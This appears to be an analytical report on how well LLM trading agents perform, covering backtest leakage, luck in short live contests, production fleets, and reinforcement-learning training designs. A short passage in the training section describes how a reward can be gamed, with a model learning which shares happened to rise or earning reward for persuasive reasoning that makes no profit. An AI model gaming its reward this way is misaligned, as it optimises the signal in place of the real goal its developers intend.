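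Testing on prominent companies can cause a similar bias even if none of them fails, because many became prominent by doing well. Li, Cao and colleagues drew four of InvestorBench's seven shares from the companies with the most news in their dataset. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o remembered prices best for well-known companies, so testing on their shares can also increase leakage.

Wang measured the effect of the list by calculating the average return for each of 88 combinations of news type and holding period. Compared with a fund that tracks the S&P 500, 14 combinations had returns that seemed too large to be chance. Compared with the average of the 56 shares in the test, only four did, about as many as chance alone would produce. Most of the apparent opportunities therefore came from the choice of shares, which as a group had beaten the index.

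### Short periods and lucky winners

All seven shares in InvestorBench rose during the test, by between 11% and 52%. An agent that bought early and did little else would have looked skilled. A single good year can also dominate a longer test. In Wang's data, buying before every announcement earned 0.71% per announcement in 2020 but only 0.18% over all three years.

Short tests are even less reliable when a developer tries many strategies and reports the best. Suppose every strategy is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over a test of T years, the measured ratio has a standard error of about 1/√T, or 1.0 for one year and 1.4 for six months. The table shows the average measured Sharpe ratio of the best strategy, assuming the strategies are independent.

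| Strategies tried | Six months | One year | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, the best of 100 worthless strategies will typically beat the risk-free rate by about 50 percentage points in a one-year test, but its expected advantage the next year is zero.

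A worthless strategy has about a 3% chance of matching FinMem's Sharpe ratio of 2.68 over six months. If a developer tries 24 such strategies, the chance that at least one matches it is about 50%. A published Sharpe ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many models, settings and shares its developers tried, although this doesn't show that FinMem's result was luck.

A developer who runs the same model several times can choose the best result to report. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that two runs differing only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Li, Cao and colleagues limited this selection in InvestorBench by reporting the median of five runs.

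Agents can also search for strategies themselves, trying many in a single run. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) deals with this by recording every version an agent evaluates and scoring the final one on 360 later months that the agent can't see. Even with 30 years of hidden data, a weak but genuine predictor can score worse than a simple average of past returns.

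### Trading costs and overlapping days

Small gains can vanish once a backtest includes trading costs. Wang charged 0.05% for each purchase or sale. At three times that cost, the average gain of 0.18% from buying before every announcement became a loss of 0.02%. Agents that trade more often need a larger advantage to cover their costs. At the original rate, an agent that buys and sells its whole portfolio 50 times a year loses about 5% of its money to trading costs.

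How a developer splits the data can also leak answers. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*, the company Everesteer asked agents to rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 days. The 20-day periods for two neighbouring days have 19 days in common. If a developer assigns days at random to training and validation (checking a strategy on data held back from training), a strategy can train on Tuesday's answer and then be tested on Wednesday's, which is almost the same.

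When validation days were chosen at random, the validation score was more than 0.2 above the private test score in 26 of 28 runs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. With validation days in chronological order, the median validation score across 115 runs was 0.009 below the private test score. These are a company's own results, as reported by a news outlet, but the overlap explains why random days would inflate validation scores.

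### KTD-FIN: hiding the names

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built KTD-FIN to separate memory from investment skill. Agents trade shares in the CSI300, an index of large Chinese companies, starting with 1 million yuan. They see prices, trading volumes and quantities calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. Orders go through at the next day's opening price, with costs of 0.05% for buying and 0.15% for selling.

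The harness can hide the company names, the dates or both. It replaces a share's code with an alias such as "asset_0006" and a date with a day number, in the prompt and every tool result. The returns and other measures stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues tested one model, Step-3.5-Flash, in three modes over periods of about 43 trading days. In memory-only mode, the agent sees share codes and its own account but no market data. In fixed-candidate mode, it also receives signals for a short list of shares. In open-research mode, it has six tools for checking the market, screening shares, examining one share, comparing several, reviewing its portfolio and testing planned orders for risk. The table gives median returns.

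| Mode | Names and dates visible | Names and dates hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| Fixed-candidate | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Open-research | −2.11% | −1.83% |

The memory-only results show that names alone are enough to make the model trade. It kept its money in cash when the names were hidden. The trades it made from memory weren't profitable.

The fixed-candidate results show how well the model selects shares from good data. The model lost more than 3.5% with or without the names, so its main difficulty here was turning the signals into profitable trades. The ten periods included two strong rises and one sharp fall, but the index's median return over them was close to zero.

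The model lost 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points less with the research tools than with the table, but neither mode did better than holding cash. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the tools, although open research also lets the agent choose from more shares.

Hiding the names changed the model's explanations more than its returns. With names visible, the explanations described Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", which was not in the price data. They still drew on information about companies and industries when only the dates were hidden. With both names and dates hidden, they mentioned only returns, volatility and similar measures.

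Three stronger models lost more with the names and dates hidden. The median return fell from −0.15% to −1.43% for GPT-5.5, from −2.97% to −4.07% for Doubao-Seed-2.0, and from −0.40% to −1.44% for Claude Opus 4.7. Remembered prices may explain part of this, but hiding names and dates also keeps the models from using legitimate knowledge, such as which industry a company belongs to. A simpler explanation for Opus 4.7 is higher trading costs. Its yearly trading rose from 21 to 74 times the value of its portfolio, which added costs of about 0.9 percentage points per period, most of the drop in its return.

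Zhu and colleagues then ran ten models with open research and hidden names from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index, which rose 36.9%. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues divided each day's return into three parts:

portfolio return = market return + style return + selection return

The style return comes from favouring a type of share, such as those that have risen recently. The estimate uses nine characteristics of each share, measured before the day began. Suppose the market rises 1% and an agent's preference for recent winners would normally add 0.5%. If the portfolio gains only 1.2%, the selection return is −0.3%, because the shares the agent picked gained less than the 1.5% expected from the market and its style.

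| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

(The three parts don't add up to the total return because they are averages over several runs, while the total is a median.)

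Nine of the ten models had negative selection returns, and Opus 4.7's was almost exactly zero. The profits came from owning shares in a rising market and from favouring types of share that did well. Choosing a successful style may take some skill, but we can't tell that from luck with only one period of results. An investor could get the same exposure from simpler software. Fourteen of 18 conventional machine-learning models beat the index, and the best returned 86.6% with a maximum drawdown of 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

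### What each remedy leaves open

Masking lets researchers use long periods of past data, but a model may still recognise the data. Zhu and colleagues showed masked data to ten models and asked them to identify the stock. No model ranked the right stock first more than 3% of the time. The best model included it among five guesses 10.2% of the time, against about 1.7% by chance, so masking hides most but not all of the identifying information. Text is much harder to disguise. GPT-4o identified the company in every one of the Apple, Meta and Microsoft earnings calls that Lopez-Lira and colleagues had stripped of names, numbers, places and dates.

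A model can't remember outcomes from after its training cutoff, but each new model has a later cutoff and so leaves a shorter period for testing. Wang had only 75 announcements from after every model's cutoff, so a model needed to predict more than 62.7% of them correctly for the result to be statistically significant. Good results from after the cutoff can also come from a favourable market. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a portfolio chosen by a language model that returned 29.5% a year over a period entirely after the cutoff. Its advantage remained significant after standard adjustments for risk, but QuantPedia attributes it to large technology shares during an AI boom.

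Counterfactual prices never occurred, so a model can't have memorised them. Li, Zeng and colleagues use them in FactFin, where the model writes a trading program and the software favours programs whose decisions change when the data change. They report less leakage, but they measure it with the same scores that FactFin is designed to improve. A program that reacts to meaningless noise would also appear not to rely on memory.

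*FORESIGHT-9* (2026) instead tests agents on nine invented futures. Spreading money equally across the assets beat 31 of 36 agent runs, as did a simple rule that put more money into less volatile assets. Agents can't have memorised these futures, but the results depend on how realistically the designers imagined the economy and its effect on prices.

Live tests use real prices that nobody knows in advance, so the model can't have memorized the outcomes and researchers don't have to invent a market. But researchers can't replay a live market under the same conditions, and they have to wait years for a long record.

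## Live trading results, and how much of them is luck

Most live tests of trading agents have lasted between two weeks and three months. Over periods that short, luck can easily outweigh skill.

### How long a record has to be

The t-statistic compares a result with the variation that chance alone would produce. Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-statistic is above 2 or below −2, which happens only about 5% of the time for a strategy with no skill. Dividing a measured Sharpe ratio by its standard error, about 1/√T over T years, gives

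t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √T

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of trading to reach a t-statistic of 2. That ratio is about three times the ratio for buy-and-hold in FINSABER's two decades of data. Fifty trading days are about a fifth of a year, so a 50-day record needs a ratio of about 4.5 to reach the same t-statistic. Even a good trader can miss that threshold, because the measured ratio falls below the true one about half the time.

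| Length of record | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 | Chance that a trader with a true ratio of 1 reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days of cryptocurrency trading | 9.3 | 4% |
| 50 trading days | 4.5 | 6% |
| One year | 2.0 | 16% |
| Four years | 1.0 | 50% |
| Eight years | 0.7 | 80% |

Few models stay in use for that long. A model used for six months needs a Sharpe ratio of 2.8 to reach the threshold.

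Short records make leaderboards unreliable. Suppose one model has a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and another has no skill, and their returns are equally variable and unrelated. The better model will be ahead 62% of the time after 50 trading days and 92% of the time after four years. If 21 models all lack skill, the leader after 50 days will have a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 on average.

Real agents often hold the same shares, so their returns move together and the gaps between them are smaller. Running each model several times over the same weeks makes a ranking more reliable by averaging out the randomness in the model's choices, but it can't average out the luck of those weeks, which affects every run.

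### LiveTradeBench

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models in the same harness over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed a simulated $1,000 in shares of 15 large American companies and a simulated $500 on ten Polymarket questions. Prices and news were live, and trades cost nothing. The models could hold cash but couldn't bet on a share falling.

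| | US shares | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Models in profit | 21 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Median return | 3.55% | −22.40% |
| Best return | 6.25% (GPT-4.1) | 20.54% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |
| Worst return | 1.78% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) | −57.62% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |

The table of results has no buy-and-hold return, so the 21 profits on shares may be due only to a rising market. GPT-4.1 had the best Sharpe ratio on shares, 2.64, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.2. The standard deviation of the models' Sharpe ratios was only 0.63, whereas it would be about 2.2 for traders without skill whose returns were unrelated. The models therefore seem to have earned much the same market return.

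The Polymarket losses are larger but also hard to interpret. Only Kimi K2's Sharpe ratio of −5.26 gives a t-statistic below −2, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 tries. Seventeen models lost money, but they all bet on the same ten questions, so one shared forecasting error could have caused many of the losses.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents' daily decisions had any value. They recalculated each return as if the agent had held the portfolio it chose several days earlier. On Polymarket, the older portfolios did about two percentage points worse. On shares, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03 points. The agents' newer decisions thus seem to have helped on Polymarket, although most agents still lost money there.

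### Do better models earn more?

LMArena scores models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Yu and colleagues compared these scores with the models' returns and found a rank correlation of 0.054 on shares and −0.38 on Polymarket. They conclude that high general ability doesn't imply good trading.

Twenty-one models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5 for shares and from −0.7 to 0.1 for Polymarket. The shares result is therefore compatible with a moderate positive correlation, a moderate negative one or none. The Polymarket result is some evidence that higher-rated models did worse, but it is not statistically significant.

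Luck could also hide a real relationship between general ability and trading skill. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.6, but luck causes three quarters of the variation in returns. The correlation between ability and returns is then only 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.3.

Testing a narrow range of models also lowers the correlation. If the models in a test vary half as much in ability as models in general, a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.35. Luck would then reduce it to about 0.18, and researchers would need about 240 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. LiveTradeBench covered a fairly wide range, from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-5, but left out the small models most likely to fail outright.

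The true correlation may also be zero, because greater ability earns no extra return in an efficient market. LMArena may be the wrong measure of ability too, since people's preferences between chat answers are only loosely related to financial judgement.

Yu and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning models had no advantage in trading, though their results are mixed. OpenAI's o3, one of the reasoning models they name, had the second-best return on shares and the second-worst on Polymarket.

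### AI-Trader

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models less help. They started with only their holdings, current prices and a set of tools, and had to find news and company data themselves. They traded American and Chinese shares from 1 October to 7 November 2025 and ten cryptocurrencies from 1 to 14 November. The benchmarks were QQQ (a fund that tracks the NASDAQ-100) and indexes of Chinese shares and of cryptocurrencies.

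| Model | US shares | Chinese shares | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.56% | 1.31% | −14.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.39% | −1.23% | −12.18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.11% | 0.84% | −15.30% |
| GPT-5 | 1.56% | −3.53% | −16.41% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.39% | −3.86% | −16.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06% | −1.53% | −18.63% |
| Benchmark | 1.87% | 1.65% | −14.30% |

Three models beat the benchmark on US shares, one on cryptocurrency and none on Chinese shares. Fan and colleagues infer that agents beat the market more easily where trading is liquid, as in the United States. The inference is weak because each market was tested over only one short period. MiniMax-M2's returns had an annualised volatility of 25.4%, which means a typical swing of about 8.5 percentage points over 28 trading days. Its lead over QQQ was 7.7 points, slightly less than that. A better test would compare the lead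 with the volatility of the gap between the two returns, which the paper doesn't report. That volatility is probably lower, because MiniMax-M2 and QQQ held many of the same shares.

The paper also credits good risk control for the best results, but this is hard to judge because a similar defensive approach helped DeepSeek V3.1 in the US and hurt it in China. On 10 October, after reading about new tariff threats, DeepSeek cut technology shares from about 99% of its US portfolio to 70% and raised cash to 17%. The Nasdaq index fell by more than 3% that day. Two weeks later, DeepSeek held defensive energy and bank shares in China and missed a rally.

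DeepSeek's lead in cryptocurrency also came partly from a cautious allocation. It held up to 41% of its money in cash while prices fell, but that doesn't show that it predicted the fall.

### Agent Market Arena

Agent Market Arena (Qian, Peng and colleagues, *When Agents Trade*, 2025) varies both the model and the harness, combining five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with four agent designs. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory. In TradeAgent, several analysts debate before one agent decides. HedgeFundAgent combines the views of sub-agents that imitate famous investors. DeepFundAgent uses its trading history along with news and price indicators.

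Each agent made one decision a day on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and ether from 1 August to 30 September 2025. All started with the same simulated capital and could profit from falling prices as well as rising ones. The table shows the range of returns across the five models.

| Design | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 10.6% to 40.8% | −13.9% to 3.8% | −7.1% to −1.2% | −6.4% to 5.6% |
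| TradeAgent | −38.7% to 21.9% | −9.5% to 14.6% | −14.5% to 5.0% | −12.9% to 9.8% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | 23.7% | −9.1% | 39.7% |
| DeepFundAgent | −15.4% to 13.9% | −1.1% to 5.5% | −8.2% to 1.7% | −13.1% to 18.0% |
| Buy-and-hold | 46.9% | −6.9% | 0.7% | 18.6% |

In Qian and colleagues' results, only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset beat buy-and-hold, and none of the 20 agents did so on Tesla. These results don't support their conclusion that agents can consistently beat buy-and-hold.

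The Tesla results also show why a statistically significant Sharpe ratio may have nothing to do with skill. InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 had a ratio of 6.47 (a t-statistic of about 2.6), but buying and holding the stock, which takes no trading skill, had a ratio of 6.00 (a t-statistic of about 2.4).

Their other main conclusion is that an agent's design affects returns more than the model does. Much of the support for this comes from HedgeFundAgent, whose returns were identical to two decimal places with all five models. Either its rules for combining opinions left the models no influence or the data contain an error. HedgeFundAgent's results on BioMarin and ether also make up ten of the 23 wins over buy-and-hold, because each is counted once per model.

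Without HedgeFundAgent, average returns differ more between the three remaining designs than between the five models on Tesla and ether, but less on Bitcoin and BioMarin. This comparison is rough because each average covers only three or five agents, but it gives no clear reason to choose the design before the model.

### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, used real money. In its first season, from 18 October to early November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a price and have no expiry date. The models could hold positions worth up to 20 times the money behind them. At that leverage, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake.

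Sources differ on the final figures. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives one set of returns. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances announced by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and notes that the results on the tournament's website looked even worse.

| Model | Return according to Sina | Return from Azhang's balances |
|---|---|---|
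| Qwen3-Max | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

Both sources have the same top two and GPT-5 in last place. By either count, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their money.

The standings changed a lot during the 17 days. Blockhead's *AI models battle in live crypto trading competition* (2025) reported on 21 October that DeepSeek was up more than 35%. By about 27 October, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money (magnusross, *Zero alpha*, 2025), but they lost most of those gains in the final week.

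At that high point, magnusross simulated random trading with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the best model. If six traders each had an independent 10% chance of doing that well, at least one would do so 47% of the time. Even the season's most impressive result was therefore weak evidence of skill.

Nof1 also made the task difficult by giving the models only numerical market data, without news. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* quotes Azhang's view that language models don't handle such data well. The season's results may be a poor guide to how the same models would trade with better information.

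The next contest, Season 1.5, ran from 20 November to early December 2025 and used tokens that follow the prices of American technology shares. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest. One version had no extra rules, one required strict limits on losses, one showed each model the other models' results, and one allowed maximum leverage. A student project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, lists the models as Grok 4.20, Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max.

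ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that all 32 together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 did best. Sina reports that Grok returned 34.59% in the version that showed rivals' results but 12.11% across all four versions, so it averaged less than 5% in the other three. The 34.59% return is the best of 32 results over about two weeks.

Azhang concludes that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software around them. The results fit the first claim, but the contests didn't test the second. Nof1 also has a commercial interest in the second claim, because it is building a system that lets ordinary investors create trading agents. Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to run a longer contest and give the models web search and more reasoning time.

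### Do the same models keep winning?

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) runs a similar test in foreign exchange, called Agentic Trader. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues report on the first six weeks of live trading by ten models under identical conditions. HKU reports returns ranging from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. Kimi and ByteDance's Seed also did well, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude and MiniMax lost heavily. The order of returns didn't fully match HKU's ranking of the models' reasoning.

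If these contests measured a lasting skill, the same models should do well in several of them. Qwen came first in the foreign-exchange contest and in Alpha Arena's first season. But in AI-Trader, which overlapped with that season, Qwen3-Max came fifth of six on American shares and last on Chinese ones. MiniMax led AI-Trader on shares but was among the biggest losers in the foreign-exchange contest.

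GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 allow a closer comparison, because the same versions took part in three of the tests.

| Test | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, US shares | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | −24.0% | −4.7% |
| AI-Trader, US shares | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| AI-Trader, Chinese shares | −3.5% | −1.2% |
| AI-Trader, cryptocurrency | −16.4% | −12.2% |
| Alpha Arena, first season | −62.7% | 4.9% |

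DeepSeek did better in five of the six tests. If the models were equally good and the tests were independent, it would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The tests overlapped in time, so the evidence is weaker than that. The order reversed in foreign exchange, though HKU may have used different versions of the models.

Results pooled across contests are more informative about agents in general. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tallied the results of 11 trading contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. With several models in each contest, at least one would usually make a profit by luck alone. The poor medians are harder to explain by luck, although contests held in the same months share the same market, so their results are not independent.

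Public contests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, and that anyone who builds a successful one has good reason to keep it secret. Agents in these contests lack the private research and fast trading systems of a large fund.

### Two production fleets

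The most detailed record comes from DXRG, a company that operates trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of these agents.

In the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that mostly have no use beyond speculation, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. The money was real, and every agent used the same Qwen3 model. The median account ended with 49% of its starting balance, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Fees were 2.3% per trade, so an account that traded its entire balance 30 times would have lost half to fees alone.

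The agents' results are not independent, because agents that share a model and see the same market can make the same mistake in large numbers. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour.

The second fleet traded about 100 kinds of perpetual futures from June to August 2026, with around 100 agents active at a time. Most traded simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices. By 26 July, the fleet had lost $217,000, about a third of it in fees. The simulation left out some costs of real trading, so real accounts would probably have lost more.

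Barton and colleagues compared this fleet with ordinary traders on the same exchange whose accounts held between $1,000 and $100,000. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades, while people made money on 50% of theirs. Over a week, 15% of the agents' accounts were profitable, compared with 53% of people's.

The nine-percentage-point gap in winning trades is less certain than it looks, because trades opened on the same day depend on the same market moves. Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes their margins of error about 2.5 times too small. Correcting for it reduces the gap from about 3.4 standard errors to about 1.4. The agents also bet on rising prices in 78% of trades, compared with 60% for people, so a few days of falling prices would hurt them more.

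The gap between the agents' and people's accounts over the week is too large for sampling error to explain easily, but it could reflect the direction of the market. The people came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may include too many successful traders. The comparison shows that this fleet of agents did worse than this group of people in one week of August, but it doesn't establish that people trade better than language models in general.

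### Settings, models and luck

The second fleet's settings determined much of its behaviour. Users chose a risk level from 1 to 5, and each extra level raised an agent's leverage by about 0.4 on average. Stable differences between agents, including these settings and the users' written instructions, accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. The 60% doesn't apply to returns, so it isn't evidence that better settings would have made the agents profitable.

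The harness's display also affected which cryptocurrencies the agents chose. It showed each agent the three that had risen most, and agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose the third as the fourth, which was similar but not listed. An evaluation that compares models in one harness may therefore partly measure how each model responds to a particular list.

Barton and colleagues compared models directly by replaying 416 situations from seven days of trading. For each situation, they calculated how far each model's decision fell short of the best achievable result. The average shortfall for three models, including Claude Fable 5, was between 2.63% and 2.64%, and none of the differences were statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.46). Running Fable 5 cost $204, about 25 times as much as running Qwen3.7-Plus.

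This does not establish that the models are equally good traders. In a version of the replay where the agents had to trade, all of them chose positions about as well as chance would, so the test could not rank them by skill. Two of the three models also came from the same Qwen family, and seven days contain few independent market moves.

DXRG, the operator, sells access to agents and is training its own model, so it benefits from the study's conclusion that settings and specialised training matter more than the choice of a general model. It also controls the data and the comparison group. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its own losses, and Barton and colleagues report that they had to retract three earlier findings.

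They also measured luck directly. Groups of agents with identical instructions differed by about $3,500 in profit. In another test, moving an otherwise identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a gain of $21 into a loss of $88. A developer who saw gaps like these when comparing two prompts could easily attribute them to the prompts rather than to luck.

### Trading too often, leaving too late

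Agents given the same instructions trade at very different rates. In one version of Season 1.5, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade moved a tenth of the account and cost 0.05% of the amount traded, Qwen would have spent about 7% of its money on costs and Grok less than 1%. Leverage would multiply both figures.

However, frequent trading doesn't always go with poor results. In AI-Trader, the two models that traded least on US shares, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, both trailed the benchmark. Jiang and colleagues found that more trading did not bring higher returns in foreign exchange. These comparisons can't separate the effect of how often a model trades from the effect of how good its decisions are.

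Qwen was one of the most selective traders when it won the first season of Alpha Arena, making only 43 trades, but it became one of the busiest in a later season, when the market and instructions had changed. This does not fit well with Azhang and others' description of the models as having stable investing "personalities". According to Sina, Nof1 found that small changes in wording can alter how often a model trades, how much it stakes and whether it expects prices to rise or fall.

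Agents sometimes trade on news that doesn't matter. On 13 October 2025, most agents in LiveTradeBench switched from No to Yes on whether Russia and Ukraine would agree a ceasefire that year, after two headlines that seemed relevant. The price barely moved. DXRG's agents similarly favoured cryptocurrencies that had just risen. Prices had risen by an average of 1.4% in the four hours before the agents bought, but showed no clear gain in the four hours after.

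Agents also sized and closed their positions badly. DXRG's second fleet used a median leverage of five times in both calm and volatile markets, so it took far more risk when prices were moving quickly. The exchange forcibly closed positions when losses had used up the money behind them. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. Agents that first calculated how far the price could move before a forced closure did not choose smaller positions.

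The price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours in 43% of the second fleet's 6,400 positions, but almost half of those positions still lost money. This overstates how badly the agents timed their exits, since nobody knows in advance where a price will peak, and some of the favourable moves may have come after the agent had sold.

For a fairer comparison, Barton and colleagues recalculated the results as if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result improved by 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding forced closures. The agents were therefore too slow to leave losing positions. But none of the 16 exit rules tested made the fleet profitable, so late exits explain only part of its losses.

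An agent may also choose differently when it sees the same information again. When Barton and colleagues ran each situation three times and required a trade, Fable 5 changed its choice of cryptocurrency or the direction of its bet in 35% of cases. The Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. These changes did not measurably worsen results, since every choice was about as good as a random one. But they make a single live run even less informative, because the same model could have held quite different positions over the same weeks.

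## Training and system designs that narrow the gap

Luck makes live trading records hard to interpret, and it also makes it hard to train a better trader, because training depends on identifying which decisions were good. Developers have tried changing what models learn from, letting agents learn while they work, handing calculations to conventional algorithms and setting limits outside the model.

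### Why training favours checkable tasks

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. A common version, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. The advantage of each attempt is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

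If three of eight programs pass their tests, each passing program has an advantage of about 1.3 and each failing one about −0.8. Training then shifts the model towards the programs that passed.

This only works if the reward separates good attempts from bad ones. If rewards have a standard deviation of s, detecting an average difference of d with a t-statistic of 2 takes about (2s/d)² samples.

If a new method raises the pass rate on a set of unit tests from a known 30% to 70%, the improvement d is 0.4 and the standard deviation s of a single result is about 0.46. Detecting the improvement takes (2s/d)² attempts, or about five. If a new method of choosing shares adds 0.05 percentage points a day, or more than 12% a year, and daily returns have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting the improvement takes (2 × 2/0.05)² = 6,400 trading days, or about 25 years.

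Reinforcement learning can still improve models on coding tasks when the feedback is noisy. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), researchers trained a small model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. Their theory predicts that such noise mainly slows learning, provided the checker still favours correct programs over wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports consistent results across several kinds of noise and families of models.

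A developer can overcome independent errors like these by running more attempts, but more attempts don't add market history. If the model buys the same share on the same day in eight attempts, it gets the same return each time, and rerunning them doesn't change that return. The model can then earn a high reward by learning which shares happened to rise.

### Rewarding reasoning as well as profit

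Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, tried to prevent this by having a second model check the reasoning behind each trade. Their method has four steps:

1. Qwen3-8B reads a day's financial news and market data, along with one of 15 investment styles, and chooses a portfolio of Chinese shares.
2. The software calculates r, the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus that of the CSI 300 index.
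3. A second model checks whether the news supports the reasoning, whether the reasoning supports the choice, and whether the news supports the choice. The average of the three scores is s, between 0 and 1.
4. The reward is r × (0.5 + s) after a gain and r × (2 − s) after a loss.

A 4% gain therefore counts as 6% if the reasoning gets a perfect score and as 2% if it gets zero. A 4% loss counts as 4% with a perfect score and as 8% with zero. Sun, Sun and colleagues argue that halving the reward for a lucky, poorly reasoned gain reduces its variance to a quarter. That is correct for gains, but the same formula doubles poorly reasoned losses, which quadruples their variance.

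The formula also rewards convincing reasoning when the trades make no money on average. If a strategy is equally likely to gain or lose 4%, and its reasoning always gets a perfect score, its average reward is 1% although its average profit is zero. The second model can check whether a trade follows from the news, but not whether the news predicts returns.

Training used data from July 2024 to June 2025, and the test covered July to October 2025 in China and the United States. Sun, Sun and colleagues report that this reward transferred best to American shares and produced the most consistent reasoning. Testing on later months and a second country is a strength, but four months is a short record, and the later months may not represent a different market regime. The training year also contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods, regardless of how many examples the 15 styles generate.

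### Trading-R1

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, a separate project, trained a model to give ratings instead of rewarding it directly for profit:

1. For each share and date, software calculates returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, divides them by recent volatility and combines them into one score. The top 15% of scores become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and 3% "strong sell".
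2. A stronger model, such as o4-mini, recommends a trade. Other models write out reasoning that could have led to the recommendation, because the stronger model doesn't reveal its own.
3. Qwen3-4B learns from these examples and then through reinforcement learning, in three stages. It learns to organise an investment report, then to support its claims with quotations, and finally to choose a rating.

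The data covered 12 large American companies and two funds from January 2024 to May 2025. Xiao and colleagues tested the model on data from June to August 2024, which they had excluded from training. The table shows the model's average return across five companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

| Model | Average return over three months |
|---|---|
| Trading-R1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% |
| Trained on examples only | 1.8% |
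| Trained by reinforcement learning only | 1.5% |
| o3-mini | −0.7% |
| Qwen-4B without this training | −1.1% |
| o4-mini | −1.5% |

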